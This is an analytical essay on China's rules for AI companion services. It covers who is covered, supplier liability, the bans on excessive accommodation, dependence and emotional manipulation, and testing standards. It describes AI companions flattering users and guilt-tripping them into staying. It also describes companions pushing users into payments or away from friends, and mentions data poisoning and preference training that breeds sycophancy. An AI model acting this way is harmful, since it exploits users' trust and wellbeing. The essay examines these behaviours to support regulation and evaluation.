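TC260 could settle the definition of emotional interaction, which Singer and Sheehan named in February 2026 as a key issue for the committee's planned companion standard. TC260 does not appear to have published that standard by late November, when Ma Yufei was still asking in the Legal Daily how standards should turn the Measures into testable parameters. Ma describes three technical features that could serve as a starting point: a persona that the company designs, including a name, a tone and even a life story; emotional responses whose effect depends on their strength, frequency and timing; and memory that accumulates. A tester could examine all three in the product without reading users' private conversations. For now, companies have to classify their own services, just as they have to judge dependence without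 a numerical threshold.

### Five hard cases

**A general assistant as a confidant.** Suppose a woman talks to a general assistant about her divorce every night for three months. The company markets the assistant for questions and office work and has given it no persona. She has had a sustained emotional interaction, but it is less clear that the company offers one. Article 2 regulates the provision of a service, which is a reason to look at the assistant's design. If the assistant starts each conversation afresh, only she keeps the relationship going. If it remembers the divorce and asks how the court hearing went, the memory feature helps sustain the relationship, and the company will find it hard to claim the exclusion for question answering.

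A test based on actual use would protect more people, but the company would have to monitor intimate conversations to learn whether the Measures applied to it. One user's habits could also change the legal status of a product with millions of users. ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have judged their services by design rather than use, since they withdrew their user-created agents but kept the general assistants. 董 and 汪's proposed wording would probably confirm that choice, because companionship is not a general assistant's main function, but it would also leave out services in which many people now confide.

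Suppose an AI English tutor detects that a pupil panics before tests, and starts the following week's lesson with a joke and an easy exercise. Under Hong's test this is emotional interaction, because the tutor recognises a mood and adapts to it, and the interaction continues from week to week. On the functional view it is still teaching, because the comfort serves the lesson. Geopolitechs, discussing language tutors under the draft, suggested considering the purpose of the interaction, the intention behind the design and the depth of the relationship. By those criteria this tutor probably falls outside the Measures. It would probably be covered if it began messaging the pupil at weekends to ask whether she felt lonely.

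董 and 汪's redraft would still leave it unclear whether AI tutors are covered. It excludes teaching knowledge but includes products that simulate the relationship between teacher and pupil, and a good AI tutor does both. Whether they are covered matters a great deal to providers because most pupils are minors, for whom the Measures have special rules.

In a fantasy game, a shopkeeper run by a language model might remember a player's gifts and, over several weeks, begin to confide in the player. The list of exclusions does not mention games. It ends with "etc.", so it could extend to them, but only to games that involve no sustained emotional interaction. Article 4 names the press and publication authorities, which regulate video games, among the supervising departments, so the drafters may have expected the rules to cover some games.

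California exempts game characters that can discuss only the game and that avoid high-risk subjects. 董 and 汪 want a similar exemption for characters that are confined to plot, play and scenery and do not touch on mental health or self-harm. Under that rule, a shopkeeper character could haggle and talk about dragons for months, but the game would lose its exemption if a player said he wanted to die and the shopkeeper discussed it with him. Developers would therefore have a clear incentive to restrict what characters can talk about. A dating game that encourages attachment to an AI-driven lover would struggle to qualify even if the lover stayed within the story. Under the present text, such a game is close to a companion app.

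In June 2026, the Chinese robot maker UBTECH presented a line of lifelike humanoids for emotional companionship, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. The company told Southern Metropolis Daily that the robots were for adults and that it treated the Measures as its minimum standard. It also said the robots offered companionship rather than intimacy, describing them as "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". That distinction does not exclude them from Article 2, which explicitly names companionship.

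A robot's body does not exempt it either, since it speaks and listens and Article 2's list of forms is open-ended. A maker might have a better argument from a change in wording, because the draft covered "products or services" while the final text mentions only services. The seller of a doll that runs its model entirely on board, with no account and no connection to the company, could claim to have sold a product rather than a service. A regulator could reply that the doll still provides the interaction whenever it is used. 段 and colleagues treat children's companion toys as a typical case of emotional AI with a body. They add that such devices bring further dangers, such as collisions and constant recording in the home, which other rules and standards cover. They also doubt that a body necessarily deepens attachment, because text or voice alone leaves more to the imagination.

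A counselling chatbot that listens to users' worries every evening clearly offers emotional support. If it also provides health care, Article 31 requires it to follow the health authorities' rules as well as the Measures. Likewise, an AI friend that sells financial products must follow the financial regulators' rules as well as the Measures.

### Model suppliers and foreign companies

A model developer may sell access to its model through a programming interface to a start-up, which builds a companion app on it. The start-up deals with the public and is clearly a provider, but it is uncertain whether the developer is one too. The draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to provide human-like interaction services, and the final text removed even that definition. Article 11 adds to the uncertainty by setting duties for providers that pre-train or fine-tune models.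 The start-up may do neither, while the developer does the pre-training but does not deal with users directly.

The developer is probably not a provider under the Measures, because it offers the companion to a company and not to the public. The 2023 rules on generative AI still apply to it, since they expressly include services offered through programming interfaces. But those rules contain little about emotional dependence, so the developer may have no specific duty to change how the model behaves, even though it is best able to do so.

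董 and 汪 would divide providers into direct ones, which serve users, and indirect ones, which supply models, interfaces or other key technology. An indirect provider that did not know how its customer used the model would have only general duties, such as using lawful training data and maintaining basic security. One that knew or should have known, and took no reasonable steps, would be liable in proportion to its fault. They would also expect indirect providers to ban emotional manipulation in their terms of use, watch for risky patterns of use and cut off customers where necessary. This matches responsibility to knowledge and control, but it could encourage developers to avoid learning what their customers do. The "should have known" standard is meant to prevent that, though a supplier with thousands of customers could dispute what it should have noticed.

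Whether the Measures cover a foreign company's service depends on where its users are. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese companies and that its wording could cover services offered from abroad. The final text keeps the reference to the public within China. An American companion app that sells subscriptions in yuan through a Chinese app store is therefore covered. An app that blocks Chinese users is probably not, even if someone in Beijing gets around the block. A Shanghai company's app for users in Brazil also falls outside the Measures.

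The rules would be awkward to enforce against a foreign provider. Providers must send their safety assessments to the CAC office of the province where they are located, but a foreign provider may not be located in any Chinese province. It is more practical for the authorities to restrict access to the service within China. App stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules (Article 25), and the 2023 rules on generative AI let the CAC have foreign services blocked by technical measures.

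### Digital virtual humans

A separate set of draft rules covers digital virtual humans, such as virtual news presenters, pop idols and the animated clerks on government websites. The CAC published the draft in April 2026, a week before it issued the Measures, and took comments until 6 May. The rules were still in draft on 5 August, when the law professor Chen Bing published *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈兵, 2026), urging the authorities to bring them into force soon. Chen describes a digital virtual human as a figure that exists in a non-physical world, imitates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, a personality or the ability to interact. A computer or a real person can control it.

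According to 段 and colleagues, the Measures concern how an algorithm interacts with people, while the virtual human draft concerns whose identity the algorithm assumes. A text-only companion, which needs no face, falls under the Measures alone. A virtual newsreader whose movements an actor controls would fall under the virtual human rules alone, because no AI keeps up an emotional relationship with viewers.

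The draft also divides responsibility among four parties: those who supply the technology, those who provide the service, those who use a virtual human to address others, and the platforms that spread the content. A shop that uses a virtual salesperson would share the provider's duties to disclose that the salesperson is virtual, review its content and respond to emergencies. The Measures do not divide responsibility this way, although doing so would help assign duties between the start-up and its model supplier.

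Some products would fall under both sets of rules. If a company gave a companion the face and voice of a user's late mother, and it comforted the user every night, the Measures would apply to the relationship and the virtual human rules would apply to the likeness. The virtual human rules would require a continuous notice identifying the figure as a digital human. They would also protect the personal interests of the dead, which the synthetic media rules do not cover.

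## Excessive accommodation, induced dependence and emotional manipulation

Article 8 of the Measures lists seven things that providers of human-like interaction services may not do. Most concern content, such as incitement, pornography or encouragement of suicide, but items 5 and 6 concern influence over the user. Item 5 covers excessive accommodation, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming the user's real relationships. Excessive accommodation means pleasing or agreeing with the user too much; AI researchers call similar behaviour sycophancy. Item 6 bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful interests. Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence.

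These bans protect adults as well as minors, so they cover a 30-year-old whose AI companion begs her to stay, which the older rules did not. 段 and colleagues write that the Measures target improper manipulation through simulated feeling, not emotional expression or a human-like persona as such. Providers therefore have to determine when emotional expression becomes manipulation, and the Measures give them little guidance on this.

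### How to read Article 8(5)

In Chinese, item 5 consists of three phrases: 过度迎合用户 (excessively accommodating users), 诱导情感依赖或者沉迷 (inducing emotional dependence or addiction) and 损害用户真实人际关系 (harming users' real relationships). The small comma that Chinese uses between list items joins the first two, and an ordinary comma comes before the third. The only "or" is between "dependence" and "addiction". It is therefore unclear whether a provider breaks the rule by doing any one of these things or only by doing all three.

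Translators have read it differently. The complete Japanese translation makes it one chain, in which the provider accommodates users excessively, thereby induces dependence or addiction, and harms their relationships. Latham & Watkins connects the last part with "and damaging", which also makes harm a condition. The English version of Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), on the website of the Digital China Summit, uses "or". The choice decides several ordinary cases:

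| What happens | One chain | Accommodation or inducement, plus harm | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion praises every plan, but the user is not attached to it | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A companion cultivates dependence, but the user sees friends as before | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A jealous, critical character makes a user dependent, and she drops her friends | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
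| A flattering character makes a user dependent, and she drops her friends | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The middle reading fits the wording best. The list comma marks accommodation and inducement as parallel items, and the final phrase gives the result of either. Item 6 similarly lists a means, an inducement and then a harm, and the harm there is plainly part of the offence. The middle reading also avoids the odd result in the third row, where a character falls outside the ban because it was unpleasant.

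But requiring harm means a regulator would have to wait until a friendship or marriage had suffered, and users who had no close relationships to begin with would get the least protection. The regulator could act earlier under Article 10, which does not require harm.

### What counts as a goal

The ban in Article 10 depends on what the provider is trying to achieve. The 2025 draft said that replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology and inducing addiction could not be "design goals" (设计目标). The final text, as quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily, changes this to "service goals" (服务目标). The new phrase is broader, because a company can design a harmless companion and later run it for a different purpose, for example by retraining it on the conversations that kept people online longest.

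Few companies will write down that they aim to addict their users, so a regulator would have to infer that goal from what the company measures and rewards. If a team trains its model to maximise minutes of use, tests several farewell messages and keeps the one that delays users most, that is strong evidence that it aims to stop users from leaving. Tracking daily use alone is weaker evidence, because a company also needs that figure to plan server capacity.

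The ban on making "replacing social contact" a goal cannot cover every product for lonely people, since Article 6 encourages companionship for older people. For example, an AI companion that talks to a housebound widow on days when nobody visits adds to her social contact. But if an advertisement promised that she would never need visitors again, that would be good evidence that the product was meant to replace social contact.

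### Manipulation into unreasonable decisions

Article 8(6) requires emotional manipulation or a similar method, an unreasonable decision induced by that method, and harm to the user's lawful rights and interests. 段 and colleagues think it covers investment advice and improper encouragement to spend money. If a companion acts hurt until its user buys it a virtual necklace she can't afford, all three elements are present. If it says "please, for my sake, call the doctor", it uses emotional pressure, but the decision is sensible and harms nobody. A companion that pleads with its user not to go to bed yet falls between these cases, because staying up for ten more minutes is hardly a decision that damages her lawful interests. This is one reason why the separate rule on exit in Article 19 matters.

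The 2025 draft described the methods in more detail. It prohibited "algorithmic manipulation", misleading information and "emotional traps" that induced unreasonable decisions, but defined none of these terms. An app that shows its payment screen whenever it detects sadness is an example of algorithmic manipulation. A character sets an emotional trap if it spends three weeks on a romance and then has a crisis that only a paid gift can resolve. The final text would probably still cover both, because it follows "emotional manipulation" with "等方式" ("and other such methods"). The larger change is that the final text requires harm, which the draft did not.

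Two other changes narrowed the ban. The draft listed emotional manipulation with verbal abuse as a way of damaging users' dignity and mental health. The final text mentions it only in connection with users' decisions. An AI companion that keeps a user anxious by alternating between coldness and affection, without leading her to decide anything, is therefore harder to prohibit under item 6.

The draft also prohibited false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, but the final version drops this prohibition. For example, "I will always be here" is a false promise if the company can close the service next month. The final version covers such a promise only if it contributes to dependence or to a harmful decision. It also adds a ban on excessive accommodation.

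### Telling the kinds of influence apart

A woman tells her AI companion that her sister forgot her birthday. The reply "That must have hurt, especially after you planned hers" is warm and acknowledges her feeling without making any claim about her sister. "She has never cared about you" sounds equally kind, but the companion has no basis for saying it, and it pushes the sisters apart.

A companion can agree with a user often without being excessively accommodating. If the woman says it is reasonable to tell her sister she was hurt, the companion can say "yes, I think so too" and be right. Its agreement becomes excessive when it follows her wishes instead of the facts. Suppose it first says "you could ask her what happened", she replies "no, I'm cutting her off", and it answers "you're right, you deserve better". It has changed its advice although she gave no new reason. A simple test is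 whether the companion would have sided with the sister if the sister had been the user.

Persuasion gives a person reasons she can examine. "The yearly plan is cheaper if you expect to use it for more than eight months" is persuasion, even though the company profits. "If you let the subscription lapse, I'll know I meant nothing to you" is manipulation, because it turns her affection into a reason to pay. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) describes designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. This definition covers the second message but still allows a product to be warm.

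Cui Jingzi, a legal researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argues in the Legal Daily that the test should be whether the user's decision was voluntary and genuine. Cui would consider the purpose of the interaction, how long it has continued, and whether the provider exploited emotional weakness or trust. Under that test, a provider could not defend the subscription message by labelling it "AI-generated", because a user who knows the speaker is a machine may still not have decided voluntarily.

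Dependence and addiction also differ, although item 5 names them together. Dependence concerns what a person relies on the AI for, so someone who cannot calm down or make a decision without it is dependent even if she chats for only ten minutes a day. Addiction concerns whether a person can control her use. Someone who role-plays until four every morning and keeps trying and failing to stop may be addicted without relying on the AI for comfort.

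A companion's messages can encourage dependence without encouraging compulsive use, or the reverse. "You don't need to tell Mei about this, I understand you better" encourages dependence, while "tell me how it goes with Mei" does not. "Come back before midnight or you'll lose the secret ending" encourages compulsive use, while "The chapter ends here, and it'll be here whenever you want it" lets the user stop.

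None of these distinctions works for every sentence taken alone. A tired friend might say "she never cared about you" once out of carelessness, so a pattern matters more than a single reply.

### Does accommodation breed dependence?

Four claims support the bans: accommodation makes people dependent, dependence displaces human relationships, losing those relationships harms people, and providers can prevent that harm. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

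Chinese commentary on the first claim relies largely on surveys and expert opinion. The People's Daily Overseas Edition describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces and cities, led by Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60 per cent had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. Sun attributes this partly to AI's tendency to comply, please and affirm, which spares children criticism and rejection. The explanation is plausible, but AI is also free, fast and available at night, and the survey does not distinguish between these reasons.

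董 and 汪 cite *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), by Cheng and colleagues, which tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. In its experiments, which had 1,604 participants in the version first released in 2025, people who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

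This study is the best evidence for the link in Article 8(5), because the researchers varied the accommodation itself. It also connects accommodation with harm to relationships without dependence as an intermediate step. But wanting to return to a flattering adviser is only the beginning of dependence, and the study did not follow people for months.

Other results suggest that users can become dependent without accommodation, and that accommodation does not always appeal to them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different forms of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Among heavy users, those assigned to non-personal topics tended to become more dependent, so practical talk can create reliance too. Instant affection put off some of the JiangYu users whom Lai and Cheon interviewed.

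### Does dependence displace human relationships?

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people at the end of the study. They assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how much to talk. Heavy use may have led people to socialize less, or people who were already starting to socialize less may have used the chatbot more.

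*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and analysed 4,363 chat sessions donated by 244 of them. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app for companionship. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who used the app intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little human support. The paper concludes that chatbots do not fully substitute for human connection. This casts doubt on the idea that users lose nothing by switching from people to chatbots, but the survey cannot establish whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first.

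*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It compared Reddit posts by people before and after they began using AI companions with posts by similar people who did not use them. The study also included interviews with 15 users. After starting, users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, which suggests that the companions had not simply replaced human contact. However, Reddit posts are an imperfect guide to how people live.

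Companions also have benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, the relief recurred from day to day. Feeling heard explained much of it. This matters for the law because a companion can listen closely without agreeing, so a provider could in principle reduce accommodation and keep much of the benefit. However, a week is too short to show whether companions displace human relationships, and the same product could ease loneliness in the short term but leave a heavy user lonelier after a year.

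Chinese evidence on displacement mostly concerns children. A Zhejiang Daily commentary cites a Wenzhou psychiatric hospital's survey of more than 40,000 pupils, in which about 13 per cent had problems with daily life because of excessive AI use. It also cites a survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center, in which over 20 per cent of pupils said they wanted to talk only to AI when troubled. The commentary doesn't explain how the hospital defined excessive use, and neither figure distinguishes companions from homework tools or applies to adults.

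### Is displacement a harm?

Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, argues in the People's Daily Overseas Edition that replacing people with AI is bad for young users' development, even if they prefer it. In Yao's view, young people learn to accept disagreement, refusal and uncertainty by dealing with others, and a virtual partner that adjusts to their needs gives them the wrong expectations. A mother in the same report says her son became angry when another parent warned him away from the edge of some steps. She thought an AI that always went along with him had made it harder for him to recognise good intentions.

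In the Legal Daily, Chen Zihan extends the argument to adults. Chen says that using a companion may be voluntary but is not autonomous if the service has weakened the user's ability to choose. Chen also argues that the public has an interest, because real relationships sustain families, social trust and people's capacity to act and negotiate together. This second argument needs more care, since hermits and people who work nights also have few relationships, and the state does not normally correct them. The autonomy argument justifies acting against a company that undermines someone's judgement, but it does not establish that preferring an AI to human company is itself a harm.

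Some users reject the official view of the danger altogether. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 89 Xiaohongshu posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, from the months around the Measures' entry into force. Participants disputed how the authorities defined the risks of relationships with AI companions and whether the restrictions were proportionate. The study does not measure how many users share these objections.

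Article 8(5) does not distinguish between real relationships that are worth keeping and those that are not. If a woman describes being beaten by her husband and her AI companion encourages her to leave him, the marriage suffers. Calling that a violation would be perverse, and the wording allows a different reading, since supporting someone in danger is not *excessive* accommodation. The example still shows why damage to a relationship cannot be the only test. Cui Jingzi likewise warns against restricting users merely because they have formed an attachment, and wants the law to respect ordinary emotional needs.

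### Can the provider prevent it?

Chen places the duty on providers because they control the risk, profit from it, and are best able to recognise and prevent it. 董 and 汪 add that accommodation is a design choice. Companies sell "emotional fit" and tune their systems to please users, which lengthens visits and makes people return. Companies can also compare thousands of conversations, which a user in the middle of a comforting one cannot do.

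However, a provider controls its model but not the rest of the user's life. Zhang Ying points out in Internet Law Review that mental health crises usually have several interacting causes, and that a person who discusses philosophy at length may produce the same usage data as one who is emotionally dependent. Systems that combine monitoring with human review may also be too expensive for small developers. The claim is therefore strongest for what the companion says, which the provider can change directly, and weakest for whether a particular user becomes lonely.

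### The missing threshold

Zhang Linghan, the law professor who asked for numerical thresholds, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures is the lack of a quantified standard for deciding when an AI is inducing addiction or when a user's emotions require human intervention. Without one, platforms risk intruding on users who are fine if they intervene early and breaking the law if they wait.

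Those who differ with her mostly accept the problem but propose something other than a numerical standard. Cui would replace the general ban with a list of identifiable practices, beginning with making users feel guilty to stop them from leaving and promising exclusivity to induce irrational payments. An inspector can look for both in a product without diagnosing any user. For users who seem too dependent, Cui proposes graded measures, from stronger reminders to encouragement of real social contact, with human review to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University similarly wants principles translated into auditable product rules, in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

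董 and 汪 propose assessing the user instead. Before someone opened a highly immersive feature, such as a custom romantic partner, the provider would use questionnaires and behavioural signs to estimate how vulnerable she was, and it would repeat the test if her behaviour changed. The provider would adjust the features and safeguards to the result, which she could contest. The proposal would help people whom age limits miss, such as adults with serious mental illness. But it would also have companies collect psychiatric information about people who only wanted to chat, and a lonely person who answered honestly could lose the feature she came for. The proposal does bar providers from using the results for marketing or, as a rule, to exclude anyone.

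Separating the company's conduct from the user's condition makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. Article 8 prohibits conduct, and a standard could set a maximum acceptable rate of guilt-inducing farewells, as it does for other forbidden output. Whether a user has become too dependent matters mainly for the reminders in Article 18, where a rough threshold may be enough because an unnecessary reminder is only a minor inconvenience to an adult. The final text dropped the draft's explicit duty to assess how dependent each user was, though Article 10 still requires the ability to warn of excessive dependence. The harm condition in Article 8(5) remains hard to apply, because proving damage to a user's relationships requires knowledge of her life outside the app.

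A limit on hours would be a poor substitute because it would miss someone who uses the service for only ten minutes but cannot decide anything alone, and it would flag someone who spends hours writing a story with an AI character.

### What a developer could measure and train for

Some measurements are simple. To test for accommodation, a developer can describe the same quarrel from each side and count how often the model supports whoever is speaking. It can also have a simulated user object without giving a new reason, and record how often the model changes its answer. To test how the model responds when a user tries to leave, a developer can repeat De Freitas et al.'s audit of farewells and compare the results. To test for isolation, the simulated user can say she is skipping a friend's dinner to keep chatting, and the developer can check how the model responds. These tests should also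 run over weeks of simulated conversation with memory switched on, because a model that behaves well at first may behave worse after a month.

Researchers have built tools of this kind, including INTIMA, a benchmark by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025). It sends models 368 prompts and judges whether each reply strengthens companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. Zhang Ying wrongly describes it as a measure of users' dependence based on data such as how often and how long they interact. All the models tested strengthened companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. This finding is useful for applying Article 8, but a reply that strengthens companionship is not necessarily unlawful in a product that people chose for company.

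SHIELD, which Zhang Ying also mentions, uses a second language model to watch for excessive attachment, manipulation and encouragement of isolation. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports that it reduced worrying content in replies from 10–16 per cent to 3–8 per cent. SHIELD detected only 59 per cent of the problematic cases in synthetic test conversations, so a provider could not rely on it alone.

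Training is harder, because companies commonly improve models by rewarding the answers people prefer, and Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer sycophantic ones. A developer that rewards thumbs-up ratings or longer sessions will therefore tend to produce the behaviour named in Article 8(5). It could also ask raters to judge an answer from the absent sister's point of view, penalise replies that make users feel guilty for leaving, and leave session length out of the reward. It would also have to check that overcorrection hasn't made the companion useless, for example by making it contradict users who are right or answer grief with only a referral.

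None of these tests shows whether users end up with fewer friends. To find out, a company would have to give consenting users different versions of the companion and ask them months later how often they see other people. Yao Rong similarly argues that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty if the product still leads users to keep talking and deepens their dependence.

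## What a companion may say and what it may be trained on

The first four items of Article 8 list content that a human-like interaction service may not generate, whereas the bans on excessive accommodation and emotional manipulation concern how a relationship with a user develops. Most of the content restrictions resemble rules that Chinese websites and publishers have long followed, but here they apply to replies generated during a conversation with one user.

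### What the four items prohibit

Item 1 bans content that endangers national security, honour or interests, incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or violates core socialist values. It also bans historical nihilism, the official term for accounts of the past that deny or belittle the Communist Party's record or national heroes. Other banned content includes illegal religious activity, obscenity, gambling, violence, incitement to crime, rumours, insults and defamation.

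Item 2 protects users by barring companions from encouraging, glorifying or hinting at self-harm or suicide, and from verbal abuse that damages users' dignity or mental health. A line such as "you'd finally be at peace" could break the rule because it hints at suicide, even if it doesn't recommend it.

Item 3 bans content that coaxes or tricks users into revealing state secrets, trade secrets, private matters, personal information or "work secrets", which are internal official information below the level of a state secret. It probably allows ordinary curiosity, because the Chinese verb 套取 suggests getting something out of a person by trickery. Read literally, though, the item could stop a companion from asking "how is your mother?", since the answer is personal information. Even if nobody at the company wants the answer, a companion that tells a defence engineer "if you trusted me, you'd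 say what you're building" is extracting a secret.

Item 4 bans content for minors that may lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, develop extreme emotions or pick up harmful habits. Because of the word "may", content can break this rule even if no child is harmed. The same reply can be lawful when sent to an adult and unlawful when sent to a 15-year-old, so the provider has to know whether the user is a minor.

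The 2025 draft applied its list of prohibitions to both users and providers of these services, and it banned both generating and spreading the listed content. The final wording, which Economic Information Daily reproduces in Chinese, applies only to providing the services, and these four items ban only generating content. A sentence can therefore break the rule as soon as the model produces it, even if no one shares it outside the chat. The agencies also lengthened the political part, adding references to historical nihilism and core socialist values.

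### A private conversation in character

Chen Zihan writes in the Legal Daily that content regulation deals with finished items, which have clear boundaries and so can be intercepted, deleted, labelled and reviewed. But a companion generates each reply when the user prompts it, and the user reads it moments later. The provider therefore has to shape the model in training, check each reply automatically before it appears, or both. Latham & Watkins likewise infers from Article 8 that providers need checks on training data, output filters and content moderation.

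Privacy also affects how much harm content does. A false rumour told to one person does little damage to public order, although a popular model could repeat it to millions. Encouragement to self-harm is more dangerous in private, because it comes from a character the user trusts and no bystander can object. Users also help write the conversation, but Article 8 makes no exception for content they request, and prosecutors have already brought charges over obscene chats.

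A sensible test for what a companion may say in role-play is whether the words could do the same harm without the story. Suppose a user plays a detective and asks her companion to play a murderer. "He begged, and I enjoyed it" is violent, but it describes an invented crime, and a ban that covered it would rule out most crime fiction. A working recipe for poison is different because it is just as useful outside the story. "Nobody would miss you" is a normal taunt from a murderer to a detective, but it becomes dangerous if the user said an hour earlier, out of character, that she felt worthless. A filter therefore needs to check the earlier conversation as well as the current line.

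Romantic tragedy is harder because the user is part of the story. When Juliet kills herself on stage, she asks nothing of the audience, but a companion playing Juliet to a user who is in love with the character might say "then we'll be together", which the user could take as an invitation to die.

Companions that play historical figures can also create political risks. Chinese pupils study the essays of Lu Xun, a satirist who died in 1936, and a companion playing him could quote them fairly safely. But if a user asked about today's officials, a faithful impersonation might be scathing. The provider would then be responsible for new political satire in the voice of a national icon.

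A companion that accurately played a Japanese general from the 1930s would defend the invasion of China. A novelist can use the narrator or the plot to rebut the general, but a companion would have to step out of character to correct him, and a screenshot of his speech would omit the correction. The Measures contain no exception for fiction or education, so a cautious provider will probably refuse such roles or have the general recount his career without justifying it, which would deprive history students of the chance to argue with him.

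### Rules for training data

Article 11 sets six duties for providers that pre-train or fine-tune a model. In pre-training, a model learns language from a huge body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts its behaviour with a smaller, selected set of text.

Training data must come from lawful sources and comply with the law and core socialist values. The 2025 draft also required datasets to reflect "fine traditional Chinese culture" and come from sources the provider could trace, but the final text dropped both requirements. Providers must clean the data by removing errors, duplicates and banned material, and label it with tags or judgements that guide the training. They must also inspect and update the data regularly, guard against leaks, and prevent data poisoning, in which someone plants examples to change a model's behaviour.

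Article 11 names two techniques for making output safer but does not define them:

- **Negative sampling** uses bad examples alongside good ones. If a user wants to frighten his former girlfriend, a good reply declines and asks what happened, while a bad one drafts the threat. Training makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely.
- **Adversarial training** starts with a search for prompts that make the model fail, such as a request for a suicide method disguised as a scene in a play. Developers add these prompts to the training data with safe answers, retrain the model and attack it again.

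Both techniques require harmful material. A company that wants its model to reject a separatist slogan needs examples containing the slogan, even though its training data must conform to core socialist values. The article makes sense only if companies may use such examples when they are labelled as wrong. Fiction poses a similar difficulty, because a model trained on no depictions of cruelty would write feeble villains and might fail to recognise cruelty when a user describes it.

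Companies also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. A start-up could have a larger model write sample conversations instead of collecting real ones, but if the larger model flatters people, the companion will learn to flatter them too. Article 11 requires providers to assess the safety of synthetic data before they use it to train a model or improve its main abilities. It prescribes no method, but a provider could check the sample conversations for flattery, banned content and goodbyes that make users feel guilty for leaving.

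### How the current standard tests a model

For numerical tests, providers have to turn to TC260's general standard for generative AI. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is an English text of the committee's earlier technical document, published in February 2024. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but officials can use it when they handle filings and evaluate services, so providers have good reason to follow it.

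The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations and seven violations of other people's rights. The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in fields such as medical information and psychological counselling.

Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a sample, and it must check again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the source. It must then filter all its training data. The main tests that follow are:

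| Test | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
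| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a model from passing by refusing every question. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a general-purpose model has to give acceptable answers about them.

The test uses questions that target known risks and measures the model's output before any filter changes it, so a 90 per cent pass rate does not mean that one ordinary reply in ten may be harmful. But Article 8 has no permitted failure rate, so a provider that passes the test can still break the law with a single reply. Its test results would mainly help it show that it had taken care.

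The question weighting is poorly suited to companions. A provider's bank of at least 2,000 questions must include 50 on each risk involving core values or discrimination, but only 20 on each other risk. The 20-question group includes danger to a person's physical or mental health, the risk closest to encouraging suicide. If a bank of 2,000 held only the minimum 20 questions on that risk, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten, and a companion could answer all ten dangerously and still score 99 per cent.

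The standard tests a model's answers to questions but sets no procedure for testing long conversations or role-play. A companion could pass and still encourage self-harm after playing Juliet for 40 messages. One recommended safety measure is to collect questions that lead the model to produce risky output, use them to improve it, and then test it again. This resembles adversarial training, but if developers retest with the same questions, a better score may show only that the model has learned those answers. Providers must update their test questions at least monthly, which reduces this problem.

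A separate standard for pre-training and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. It notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. When CSET published the translation, it had found no public copy of the full final text.

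### What happens to the user's chats

Article 16 covers interaction data, which includes everything a user tells her companion. Providers must protect this data with measures such as encryption and access controls. These keep out hackers and unauthorized employees, but the provider's own systems still have access to the conversation because they must process each message to answer it and check the reply.

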